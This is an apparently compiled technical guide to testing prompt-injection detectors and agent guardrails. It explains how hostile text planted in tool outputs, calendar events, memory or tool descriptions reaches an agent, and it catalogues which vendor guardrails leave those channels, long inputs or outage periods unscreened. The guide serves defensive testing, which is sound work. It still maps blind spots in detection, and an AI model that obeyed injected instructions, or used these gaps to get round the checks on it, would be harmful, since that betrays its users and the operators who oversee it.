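# Testing Guardrails and Input Classifiers Against Indirect Prompt Injection

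## What indirect prompt injection is and how detectors work

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out requests in the text they receive. An AI agent is a language model with tools, software that lets it search an inbox, open a web page, read a file or look up a bank transaction. Strangers write much of the text these tools return, so anyone who can send an email or post a review can place instructions where someone else's agent may read them. Many operators therefore add a guardrail, a check that can flag, block or alter the model's inputs or outputs. The guardrail usually includes a detector, a classifier that scores text as injected or benign.

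In direct injection, the user types the injected text into the conversation, for instance to extract a chatbot's confidential instructions. In indirect injection, a third party places it in content that the model retrieves or a tool returns. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by the user's role, which is attacker in direct injection and victim in indirect injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the indirect form and gave the first systematic analysis of it. The delivery routes it describes include web pages found by a search, emails processed by an assistant, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into the chat. Pasted text fits neither definition well, since the victim enters it but an attacker wrote it. The channel, meaning the route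 by which text enters the model's context, is what matters for testing a guardrail, and the channel for pasted text is the user's message.

Researchers have shown that such attacks work on commercial products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists an email that caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything, and a message in a public GitHub issue that led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

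### One task through an agent's loop

A harmless banking task shows where an indirect prompt injection could enter. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) takes the task from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates banking, office, travel and messaging applications. The user asks the agent to update a password and pay a bill. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the password tool and supplies the new password. Ordinary software runs the tool, which returns a tool output, a short record whose only field is the message "Password updated." The agent program appends this record to the context, the text that already holds the operator's instructions and the user's request. The model then processes the whole context again and chooses its next action, which should be a step towards paying the bill. The loop repeats until the task is finished.

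Suppose the task involves a calendar, and someone outside the company wrote the description of one event. The calendar tool returns that description with the event's title and time. The agent program appends all of it to the context, so the outsider's text is there when the model chooses its next action. The attacker needs no further access. In Liu's threat model, the attacker controls part of the data that some tool returns but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector.

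Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, give the same picture a formal shape. At step *t* the context is C = (U, H, S), where U is the user's request, H is trusted material such as the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions, and S is a set of untrusted spans, one for each tool result. The model gives each possible next action Y a probability P(Y | C). To find how much one component X of the context supports an action, they take X out and look at the change:

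Δ(X, Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

When an agent pays a bill because its user asked, removing the request makes the payment far less likely, so Δ is large for U. When an injection succeeds, the action depends on a particular tool result instead of the request, so removing the request changes little, but removing that tool result makes the action far less likely. Kim and colleagues find this reversal on AgentDojo in the consequential actions that attackers aim for, such as sending a message or writing a file.

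### Why position does not settle the matter

A programmer can pass data to a database through a separate slot that the database never executes, but language models have no such slot. The agent program joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and every tool output into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Markers show where a tool output begins, but they are also part of the input, and only training gives the model any tendency to treat the text after them as information rather than instructions. This is why Liu states that an agent cannot tell instructions from data "by position alone". In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already compared processing untrusted text, for a model that retrieves documents, to executing arbitrary code on a computer.

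Not every injection works. When Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models on AgentDojo with one common attack format, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs. Training evidently gives some protection, but it is far from a guarantee. Kale and Vishwanath also cite experiments in which injected text imitates a role and the model internally represents it as if it came from that role.

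A detector also cannot just look for instructions, because emails and documents are full of them, nearly all meant for people. Kale and Vishwanath give the example of a message asking its reader to bring a laptop to a workshop, which is an instruction but not an injection. They define an injection as text in a tool output that asks the agent for something that departs from the user's request. The same sentence can therefore be an injection in one task and harmless in another, so a detector that is given the sentence without the task does not have enough information to classify it.

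### From text to decision

A detector gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, which defaults to 0.5 in many detectors, and the detector flags every text whose score falls on the risky side of it. The direction of the scale varies with the software, and a tester who gets it wrong will mistake risky scores for safe ones and safe scores for risky ones. In Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, a higher score means a riskier text. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to injection, instead uses a safety score and flags any text that scores below 0.5.

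A guardrail's inspection point is the place in the agent's loop where it reads text. In the setup Liu studies, the detector screens each tool output before it enters the context, and the system either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a human. The *RAISED* setup replaces the flagged output with a notice that data has been omitted, so the agent can continue without it. In the layered systems Kale and Vishwanath describe, the detector is a first filter that passes what it flags to a slower second check and blocks nothing itself.

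Missed attacks and false alarms both cause problems. PIGuard, a small detector from 2025, gives the "Password updated." record a score of 1.00, so a system that drops flagged outputs would fail the task even though nothing malicious happened.

### Four kinds of detector

Small fine-tuned text classifiers are the easiest to add, since they need no change to the agent or the model. A standard one is Meta's Prompt Guard 2. According to its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it labels a text "benign" or "malicious" and takes about 92 milliseconds per text on a data-centre chip; a smaller version takes about 19. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the usage guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

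In a classifier of this type, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the network turns the text into a list of vectors, one per token, and a trained matrix maps the first vector to two numbers, z₀ for benign and z₁ for injected. The classifier chooses the label with the larger number. The two numbers can also be converted into a score, the probability that the text is injected, which is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)). Choosing the larger number is the same as setting the threshold for this score at 0.5.

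The developers of such a classifier decide what counts as "malicious." Meta applies the label to text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would succeed. The first version of Prompt Guard also had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the objective was too broad to be useful. Meta's target is now narrower than Kale and Vishwanath's definition, so a test set built on the broader definition will count some texts as misses even though the classifier was never meant to catch them.

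General safety classifiers, unlike injection detectors, are built to identify harmful content. The best-known family is Llama Guard, also from Meta. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model to judge either a user's message or a model's reply against a list of harms such as violence, illegal weapons and self-harm. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories violated. For a numerical score, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* takes the probability of the first token as the probability of "unsafe" and applies a threshold to it. The documentation for version 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, lists fourteen categories, which do not include prompt injection. Its template has places for user and agent messages but not for tool outputs.

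Operators can add their own categories to that template, but the mismatch isn't only due to a missing category. An injected request to forward a file or change a booking can be innocuously worded, and is harmful only because the user didn't make it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is an injection. Liu gives the judge the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether the output is meant to make the assistant act outside that request. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first token of the answer. The judge thus has the information needed to apply Kale and Vishwanath's definition. Only one of the fifteen dedicated detectors in Liu's comparison can take the user's request as input. Even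 so, the judges did not outperform the best of the dedicated detectors.

Judges are slow, taking around a second per text, and sensitive to how their prompts are worded. When Fomin tried four versions of a judge's prompt, detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms rose with detection. Fomin concludes that each prompt fixes the balance between detection and false alarms, with no threshold to adjust. That is true of a judge that returns only a verdict, but Liu's method provides an adjustable threshold by reading the token probabilities, which operators can do when they run the judge on their own machines.

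Probes classify the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input, rather than the text itself. At a chosen layer and token, these form a vector h, often called a hidden state. The probe is a simple classifier on that vector, commonly logistic regression. It multiplies h by a trained vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Kale and Vishwanath read the last token before the agent's reply, when the model has already processed the user's request and everything the tools have returned. Probes add very little computation because the model produces the activations anyway, and Kale and Vishwanath report that the AI company Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. The drawback is that an operator who rents a closed model cannot see its activations, though Fomin notes that a small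 open model running alongside can supply a substitute.

Real guardrails combine these kinds of detector and can check more than incoming text. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), a toolkit that Meta uses in production, combines Prompt Guard 2 with an auditor that inspects the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has shifted. CausalArmor runs its check only when the agent proposes a consequential action, comparing how much the user's request and each tool result influenced that action.

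### Counting right and wrong decisions

Testing any of these detectors means running it on texts with known labels and sorting the outcomes into four cells. The counts below come from a hypothetical test with 100 injected texts and 1,000 benign ones.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Injected text** | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) |
| **Benign text** | 10 (false alarms) | 990 (rightly passed) |

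The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of injected texts that the detector flags, here 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that it flags, here 10 / (10 + 990) = 1%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither changes if the tester doubles the number of benign texts of the same sort. Overall accuracy does change, and it can be high even for a useless detector. In the example it is 1,070 out of 1,100, or 97%, but a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 91%.

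If higher scores mean greater risk, lowering the threshold moves texts from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. This raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so a detection rate quoted without its false-positive rate means very little.

### Three ways a guarded system fails

An uninspected miss is an attack that passed because the text never reached the detector. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

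A classifier miss is an attack that the detector processed and scored as benign. The calendar description from the example above reaches the detector, scores on the safe side of the threshold, and enters the context with the rest of the event.

An unenforced detection occurs when the detector flags an attack but the system does not stop it. For example, the guardrail might log the flag while the agent program appends the tool output as usual.

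Only the classifier miss appears as a miss in the four-cell table. If a tester feeds attacks to the detector by hand, the "caught" cell can include texts that the live system would never have shown to the detector, as well as texts that the live system would have flagged but let through. A detector can therefore have a high detection rate in a product that it does not protect. The attack success rate, the share of attacks after which the agent does what the attacker wanted, reflects all three failures but does not show which one occurred. It also falls when the model ignores an injection that the guardrail let through.

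## Finding out which channels a guardrail inspects

Before measuring detection, a tester needs to list every channel into the model's context and record whether the guardrail inspects each one. This shows where the guardrail can miss an attack because it never inspects the channel.

A good way to draw up the list is to save the full context that the agent program sends to the model at each step of a few ordinary tasks, then trace each piece of text to its author. This reveals text the program adds itself, such as stored memory, which, according to Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, the program merges with the user's new message. For an assistant with a calendar, an inbox and a document search, the list might begin like this.

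| Channel | How an outsider's text can get into it |
|---|---|
| User message | The user pastes in part of a web page or an email |
| Retrieved passages | The document search covers files that outsiders wrote or edited |
| Tool outputs | An event description, an email body or an error message contains it |
| Tool descriptions | Another company runs the tool and writes its description |
| Memory | The agent saved notes on an earlier task that involved such text |
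| Messages from other agents | Another agent passes on what its own tools returned |
| Images and files | A screenshot, scan or attachment shows it |

Each tool needs its own row, because coverage often differs between tools. The tester should also note what the check looks for, since a filter for violent content can read a text without looking for injections. Tool-call arguments, the values the model supplies when it calls a tool, belong on a separate list because they do not bring an attack in. Checking them can still stop an agent that is about to carry out an attack.

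### Tool outputs

Tool outputs are the main route for indirect injection, but several widely used products leave them out of the standard check. One is Amazon Bedrock, a language model service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, where developers can send conversations to a model through the Converse API. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail on this API evaluates prompts and model responses, but not tool results, tool definitions or tool-call arguments. No filter checks these, including the one for prompt attacks. In the banking task from the previous section, the guardrail would check the user's request to pay a bill but not what the banking tools returned.

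AWS's definition of the threat fits this design. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes prompt attacks as user prompts. Its example of prompt injection, a bank customer typing an instruction to talk about baking, is direct injection. The protection from "prompt injection" advertised on a product page may therefore cover only direct injection.

A guardrail can run after a tool returns and still not inspect the tool's result. NVIDIA's open-source library NeMo Guardrails runs its input checks, called input rails, before every model call in an agent, including the call that follows a tool's return. But NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* lists as a known limitation that tool results bypass these rails. A tester who counted how often the rails ran would find one run per step and could easily conclude that they inspected everything.

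NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the library treats tool results as "trusted by default" and recommends output rails, which check the model's reply. These help when the harm is in the reply itself, but do little against an injection that makes the agent forward an email, because the email has already been sent by the time the agent writes its closing message. When the model calls a tool, the text part of its response is also often empty, and NVIDIA notes that some rails flag empty text by mistake. Operators can avoid this by switching off the output rails, but that removes the only check NVIDIA recommended.

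A newer, experimental engine in the same library does process tool results. Its "tool result validation" confirms that each result answers an earlier tool call, names the right tool and has a valid format. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* states that this validation does not check content safety, so a calendar event with an injection in its description would pass as long as the record was well formed. If a developer misspells the name of one of these rails, the library falls back to the older engine, which disables them, and logs only a warning. Developers can set an option that raises an error instead.

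OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, offers separate guardrails for user input, final output and tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a reception agent hands a customer's case to a billing agent, which then looks up the customer's emails, the input guardrail doesn't check those emails because it runs only for the reception agent.

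Tool guardrails can fill that gap, since they check a tool's output and can replace it with a rejection message. They run only on function tools that a developer has attached them to. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they do not run on hosted tools, which run on the provider's servers, or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying code patches. An agent with a guardrail on its email tool might therefore still read an unchecked attachment through the shell.

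Guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, can check user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output. They scan user input for attacks by the user, and both user input and tool responses for indirect injection, which Microsoft calls "document attacks". The checks on tool calls and tool responses are still in preview and are available only for agents built in the Foundry Agent Service, not for models that a developer calls directly.

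Even there, coverage depends on configuration. An agent's own guardrail replaces its underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks for violence in user input and output but not in tool calls or tool responses. The platform then doesn't scan those calls and responses for violence, even if the model's guardrail includes that check. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's, which may lack tool controls because they have no effect on a model by itself.

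AWS has added two ways to check tool outputs on Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, June 2026) announced one of them, which runs checks at a gateway, a single point through which an agent's calls to tools, models and other agents can pass. The gateway sits outside the agent's code, so a developer cannot forget to add the check to an agent. A tool that the agent reaches by another route would still go unchecked.

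Developers can also write the checks themselves. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* gives sample code for checking incoming data, tool-call arguments and tool results. AWS says the check on incoming data covers user input, data from other agents and retrieved documents, but the sample code examines only the text in the latest user message. The check on tool results reads only the text blocks in each result.

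At the third checkpoint, how the developer labels the text also matters. Bedrock applies different policies to input and output, and the sample code labels tool results as output. Redpanda, a data-platform company, says in its guide to Bedrock's policies that prompt-attack detection evaluates only input. If so, the sample code would send every tool result to the guardrail without having it checked for injection. Matsuzaki's test of a Bedrock agent used the same label, and the reported detection was of a dummy credential that the agent had fetched, not of the injected text that caused the agent to fetch it. Matsuzaki works for Datadog, which sells a competing guardrail. One demonstration cannot settle whether Bedrock checks output for injection, but a tester can do so in minutes by submitting the same flagged text under each label.

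### Text that the developer has to mark

Some guardrails process only the parts of a prompt that the developer has marked for them. On Bedrock's two older calls, InvokeModel and its streaming version, the developer marks text by enclosing it in tags. AWS warns that without tags, prompt attacks "will not be filtered". The other filters process the complete prompt when it has no tags, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. A tester who sent an insult through an untagged call and saw the guardrail block it could reasonably assume that the whole guardrail was working, even though injection detection was off.

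Once a prompt has tags, the guardrail ignores everything outside them. AWS suggests using tags in applications that combine a user's question with search results from trusted sources, since only the question may need checking. But a trusted source can hold untrusted text. A company's support database contains messages from customers, and its shared calendar accepts invitations from strangers. The inventory therefore needs to track who can write to each source rather than who owns it.

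The newer Converse call has an equivalent marker, called a guard block, but the default is the opposite. If the messages contain no guard blocks, the guardrail checks all the ordinary message text. Once a developer adds one, for instance to avoid rechecking old messages, the guardrail skips message text outside guard blocks. AWS says some filters, such as a list of banned words, may still apply to the skipped text.

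Bedrock's Converse API can return a record of how many characters the guardrail checked and how many there were in total. In AWS's example, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters. Those 39 were a request for heavy metal songs inside a guard block, and the other 33 were an instruction outside it. A sudden fall in the share of characters checked after a software update would be a useful warning. AWS does not state whether the total includes tool results, so a tester should first run a task with a tool output of known length and see whether the total rises.

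Microsoft also requires developers to mark documents when they call a model directly. The guardrail checks the latest user content. If developers want it to check a retrieved email or web page for indirect attacks, Microsoft instructs them to enclose the document in special delimiters and escape certain characters so that the safety system can parse it. If a developer pastes the email into the prompt without these steps, the guardrail may check for attacks by the user but not by the email's sender.

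### Tool descriptions, images and memory

Many agents now connect to outside tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent program requests a list of tools from an MCP server, which returns names and descriptions written by whoever operates the server. This text enters the model's context before any tool has run.

Google Cloud's screening service, Model Armor, can check traffic between an agent and Google's own MCP servers. According to Google Cloud, it screens tool calls and their responses, prompts that the server supplies, and error messages from tools, which Google identifies as a target for malicious tool authors. It does not screen the list of tools, notifications, or "resources", which are the files and other data that a server makes available. Converse also leaves tool definitions unchecked. That is probably acceptable for an operator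 who writes all the tools in-house, but it gives third-party servers an unscreened way to reach the model.

Guardrails cover images even less consistently. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service screens one image per request, in any of three file formats and up to 4 MB. It does not screen images when the request also contains text, or images embedded in files. Google Cloud also says that most products it has built Model Armor into accept only text. An assistant that reads scanned invoices could therefore have a working text guardrail that never processes the invoices.

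Some interfaces have no dedicated field for tool outputs. AWS's *Concepts* describes a newer Bedrock call that only returns scores and leaves any blocking to the application. It accepts text under a system, user or assistant role. A developer can submit a tool output under one of these roles, and the inventory should record which, because the choice may affect the score.

Neither Microsoft's list of four inspection points nor the five types of rail in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* includes memory as a separate point. Text from memory comes back as part of a later prompt, and whether the guardrail checks it then depends on where the agent program puts it. AWS's advice on tagging allows developers to leave conversation history untagged because the guardrail may have already evaluated it. That reasoning works for old user messages, but not for notes the agent made from a tool output if the guardrail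 never checked tool outputs.

### One detector, several levels of coverage

The software around a detector selects the text it inspects, so the detector's name reveals little about coverage. For example, when Model Armor runs inside Gemini Enterprise, Agent Runtime or Apigee, three Google products for running AI applications and managing their traffic, it screens the user's prompt, the final response and intermediate steps such as retrieved data and web-search results. This is close to the coverage a tester would want for indirect injection. Kong's gateway can also send traffic to Model Armor, but Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* states that the gateway submits only the last chat message by default.

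Defaults can also change between versions of one product. In one version of the *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation for agentgateway, an open-source gateway, the guardrail reads the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results by default. In the other, it reads only the system prompt and ordinary messages unless the operator widens a setting called "scope". An operator who moved from one version to the other without checking that setting could gain or lose coverage of tool results.

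In Red Hat's packaging of NeMo Guardrails, the ordinary chat endpoint checks user messages and the model's responses. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* says developers can send retrieved passages and tool outputs to a separate checking endpoint, but nothing checks that text until the developer adds the extra call.

Content can also go unscreened during an outage. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or is not available in the region. NVIDIA's tool rails instead block the request when they fail. Skipping screening keeps the application running, which may be sensible if the application is low-risk, but the tester should then record "yes, except during failures" in the inventory and find out how often failures occur.

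### Text beyond the length limit

Every detector has a maximum input length, and a long web page or email thread can exceed it. The surrounding software might then split the text and check every part, check only the beginning, or skip the check. Only the first option covers the whole text. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, or about 2,000 characters, so even a moderately long email needs splitting.

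Model Armor's injection filter has a much higher limit of 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. According to Google Cloud, when an input exceeds this limit, the filter still reports a match if it finds an injection. If it finds none, it returns the code for a skipped check instead of the code for no match. This distinction helps only if the application uses it. A program that blocks on a match and lets everything else through would treat a partly checked document like a clean one. Model Armor doesn't scan files over 4 MB at all.

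These limits have changed considerably. An older Google Cloud page gives 10,000 tokens for the same filter. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gives 2,000, and warns that detection becomes less accurate beyond that length "but no error is returned". Anyone who tested the service with long documents under the 2,000-token limit may have recorded some attacks as classifier misses when the detector never fully processed them. Test records should therefore include the limit in force at the time of the test.

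A tester can find a whole system's effective limit by taking a text that the detector reliably flags, placing it after increasing amounts of ordinary text, and noting where the flags stop. A sharp drop at one length suggests truncation, while a gradual decline suggests that the detector still receives the text but scores it lower, which would be a classifier miss.

### Checks that finish too late

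A guardrail can inspect the right text but flag it too late. In OpenAI's Agents SDK for JavaScript, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tools by the time a guardrail finds a problem and stops the run. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the guardrail. For indirect injection, the default matters mainly when a user pastes in someone else's text, because the SDK's guardrails on tool outputs run before the model receives the output.

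Bedrock has a similar option for streamed responses, which the user sees as the model generates them. In one mode, the guardrail assesses each portion before releasing it. In the other, Bedrock sends the response while the guardrail assesses it in the background.

Operators accept this risk because checks take time. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds for each inspection point. Matsuzaki measured between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds per check with Datadog's product, and the six checks in one short task added more than ten seconds. Operators have little reason not to wait if a check takes as little time as Microsoft estimates, but with delays as long as Datadog's, they might reserve blocking checks for irreversible actions and for tools that return outsiders' text.

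The point at which a platform lets developers run a check can matter as much as the check's speed. Matsuzaki compared an agent that AWS manages with one whose loop the developer controls. In the managed agent, the developer could add checks only to the function that carries out each tool call. That function receives the current call but not the conversation, and it starts only after the model has chosen the call. A developer who controls the loop can also check the call against the user's request before the tool runs.

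To detect a timing gap, the tester compares when the verdict arrived with when the next tool call began in the same run. If the call began before a flag arrived, the result is an unenforced detection, even though the log shows a successful catch.

### Checking the inventory on the live system

A tester can draft the inventory from documentation but has to confirm it on the running system. Google's instructions for its MCP integration include a simple test. The operator calls a tool with a harmless test value that the filter is known to flag, verifies that the call fails, and looks for the matching log entry. Because the value is in the tool-call arguments, this test confirms only that Model Armor checks what the agent sends. To confirm that it also checks what the tool returns, the operator needs a second test in which the tool returns the flagged text.

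The same method works for every row of the table. The tester chooses a text that the detector flags when it receives the text directly, plants it in the channel being tested, such as an event description, a retrieved file or a memory entry, and runs an ordinary task on a copy of the system with no access to real accounts. A flag shows that the guardrail reads the channel. If there is no flag, the guardrail may not read the channel, or the detector may have scored the text lower because it arrived inside a structured record. The tester can distinguish these cases by logging the exact text that each call passes to the detector. If the log contains the planted text, the detector received it and failed to flag it.

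### From coverage to an overall catch rate

With the inventory complete, a tester can work out how much a detection rate means for the whole system. For each channel *i*, let *a* be the share of all attacks that arrive through it, *s* the share of those attacks that the detector actually reads, and *d* the detection rate on the ones it reads. Then

overall catch rate = Σᵢ aᵢ × sᵢ × dᵢ

The figures in this example are invented. Users type 20% of the attacks, and the guardrail inspects all of these and catches 90%. The other 80% arrive in tool outputs. The guardrail inspects half of those, perhaps because it covers only some of the tools, and catches 60% of what it inspects.

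| Channel | Share of attacks | Share inspected | Detection rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message | 20% | 100% | 90% | 18% |
| Tool outputs | 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% |
| All channels | 100% | | | 42% |

The system catches 42% of attacks, while a test that used only typed prompts would measure 90%. The detector never reads 40% of attacks, and it scores another 18% of attacks as benign.

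Connecting the existing detector to the remaining tools would raise the overall detection rate from 42% to 66%, assuming it performed equally well on their outputs. Improving the detector without adding coverage would help less. Perfect detection of typed attacks would raise the overall rate only to 44%, and raising the detection rate on the tool outputs already inspected from 60% to 90% would bring it to 54%. Even a perfect detector could not exceed 60% overall without the extra coverage.

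The share inspected is a share of attacks rather than of text, so Bedrock's figure of 39 characters out of 72 cannot be used for it. Attackers do not spread their instructions evenly over everything the model processes. The share of attacks that arrives through each channel is harder to estimate, because an operator rarely knows it and attackers can change it. In the example, each typed attack has a 90% chance of detection and each attack through a tool output only 30%, so an attacker who learned this would switch to tool outputs. If every attacker did so, the overall detection rate would fall to 30% with no change in the guardrail. It is therefore worth calculating the overall rate for several plausible mixes of attacks and reporting the weakest channel's rate beside it.

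The formula also counts flags whether or not they stop the attack. If a guardrail only logs its detections, or the agent acts before the verdict arrives, the operator would need to multiply each term by the share of flags that prevent the action.

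## Choosing test data for direct and indirect attacks

The detection rates in that formula have to come from labelled test data, and each channel needs its own set. For calendar events, the set should contain records with an injection in the description and records with ordinary descriptions, some of which include instructions meant for people, such as how to join a call. For user messages, it should contain typed attacks and ordinary requests. Within each set, the injected and benign texts should be the same kind of document, with the same record structure and roughly the same length. Otherwise a detector can tell them apart without recognising an injection.

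The test texts should also match what the detector would receive in use. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) first tested detectors for indirect injection by scoring the injected sentences alone, but discarded the results because a deployed detector would receive those sentences inside a document.

### Typed and embedded attacks

The largest public sets contain typed attacks, and the attack usually makes up the whole text. Tensor Trust, which researchers collected through an online game, has more than 563,000 attacks, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). In an embedded set, the attack may be a sentence or two inside an otherwise harmless email, table or tool's record. These sets tend to be smaller, and the same paper describes one from NVIDIA with just over a thousand synthetic scenarios.

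Results on typed attacks poorly predict results on embedded ones. Biswas set each of three detectors to flag 1% of benign typed prompts and kept those thresholds for every test. The detectors missed only 1–14% of jailbreaks, which are typed attempts to get round a model's safety rules. They missed 69–97% of embedded instructions that changed the form of the model's answer, for example by having it reply in another language. These attacks differ in goal and wording as well as in channel, so embedding may not explain the whole gap. Results also vary greatly between typed sets. The same detectors missed 53–84% of the attacks in a second typed set.

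### What the public sources contain

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark made by inserting instructions into ordinary content. The content comes from five tasks: answering questions about emails, news articles and tables; summarising news; and repairing code. BIPIA has 250 instructions, 150 for text and 100 for code, and each goes at the beginning, middle or end of the content. Combining the content, instructions and positions gives 626,250 training prompts and 86,250 test prompts.

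The email test set has 11,250 prompts, but this total overstates its variety because the prompts are combinations of only 50 emails, 75 instructions and three positions. A detector's error on one email can affect all 225 results that use it, so testers should estimate uncertainty by resampling emails rather than prompts.

Yi and colleagues built BIPIA to measure whether models obey the inserted instructions, which GPT-4 did in 31% of cases. They also made a version without attacks, BIPIA-Clean, to check that defences did not spoil ordinary answers. BIPIA-Clean can serve as the benign half of a detector test.

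The attack labels depend on how injection is defined. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, describes BIPIA's inserted sentences as plain commands. Some ask for something harmless, such as a book recommendation. Biswas dropped these, arguing that a detector may be right to give them low scores. They count as injections under Kale and Vishwanath's definition, but not under Meta's narrower one for Prompt Guard 2. If results are reported separately for each category, testers don't have to decide beforehand whether harmless commands count as attacks.

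*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each request has a tool response with a blank for the attacker's instruction, placed in a field that an outsider could control. When the user asks about a dentist's reviews, for example, the blank is the text of a review rather than its rating. A second version of every case adds the same forceful opening to the attack. A detector that recognised only that opening could catch all 1,054 cases in this version, so a tester should run the plain version too.

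InjecAgent measures whether agents carry out the attacks, but it assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, so the tester can give the finished tool responses straight to a detector. To make benign texts, the tester can fill the blanks in the same 17 templates with ordinary reviews, notes and messages, using several for each template because there are so few templates.

AgentDojo, the source of the earlier banking task, is a simulated workplace rather than a fixed collection of texts. The original version (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024) has 97 user tasks across four application areas. Each task is paired with every attacker goal in the same area, which makes 629 cases; newer versions have more than 900. Researchers can change the attack wording separately, so a detection rate "on AgentDojo" means little unless the tester names the wording.

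After each run, software checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues report that adding a detector cut the attack success rate to 8%. Because attack success also depends on the agent, the detector did not necessarily catch 92% of attacks. To test the detector alone, a tester can replay the correct tool calls that come with each task, with and without an attack in place, and collect the outputs.

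*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks collected from people instead of templates. In a public contest, 839 participants wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not requested. They knew which defences they faced, and the organisers strengthened those defences for a second phase. The contest produced 208,095 distinct texts.

Most of these texts did not work, and some may not be real attempts, so a tester should not label them all as injections. About 29,000 triggered the email tool, whether or not a defence flagged them, and these are a good basis for measuring a detection rate. About 3,000 both triggered the tool and got past the defences. They make a useful stress test, but the selection is biased against any detector that resembles those in the contest. A language model also labelled which texts are genuine attempts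 and what strategy they use. The researchers checked 200 of these labels by hand and agreed with 198.

LLMail-Inject covers a single channel and a narrow range of goals. As Biswas points out, it also lacks a matching benign set, so a tester has to add ordinary emails in the same format.

NotInject contains only benign texts. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. After filtering the list, they had a language model write harmless sentences around the words and reviewed the results by hand. The set has 339 prompts, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words. The first Prompt Guard classified fewer than 1% of them as benign. Newer classifiers do much better, but trigger words can still cause false positives. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a classifier called Granite flagged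 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

NotInject consists of short, typed messages, so it belongs in the test set for the user channel. It should supplement everyday requests rather than replace them, because the false alarm rate depends heavily on which benign texts are used. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a detector that had near-perfect results on data like its training data but blocked about a third of a set of harmless security-related requests.

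Of the five sources, only NotInject was made specifically to test detectors.

| Source | Made to measure | What a detector test still needs |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Whether a model obeys inserted instructions | The content separated from the rest of the prompt, with clean versions as benign texts |
| InjecAgent | Whether an agent carries out an attack | Ordinary text in the same tool responses |
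| AgentDojo | Whether an agent finishes its task and resists attacks | Tool outputs collected with and without an attack |
| LLMail-Inject | Whether attackers can defeat a guarded email assistant | Ordinary emails, and a rule for which submissions count as attacks |
| NotInject | How often a detector flags harmless prompts | Typed attacks of similar length |

### The Mozilla.ai comparison

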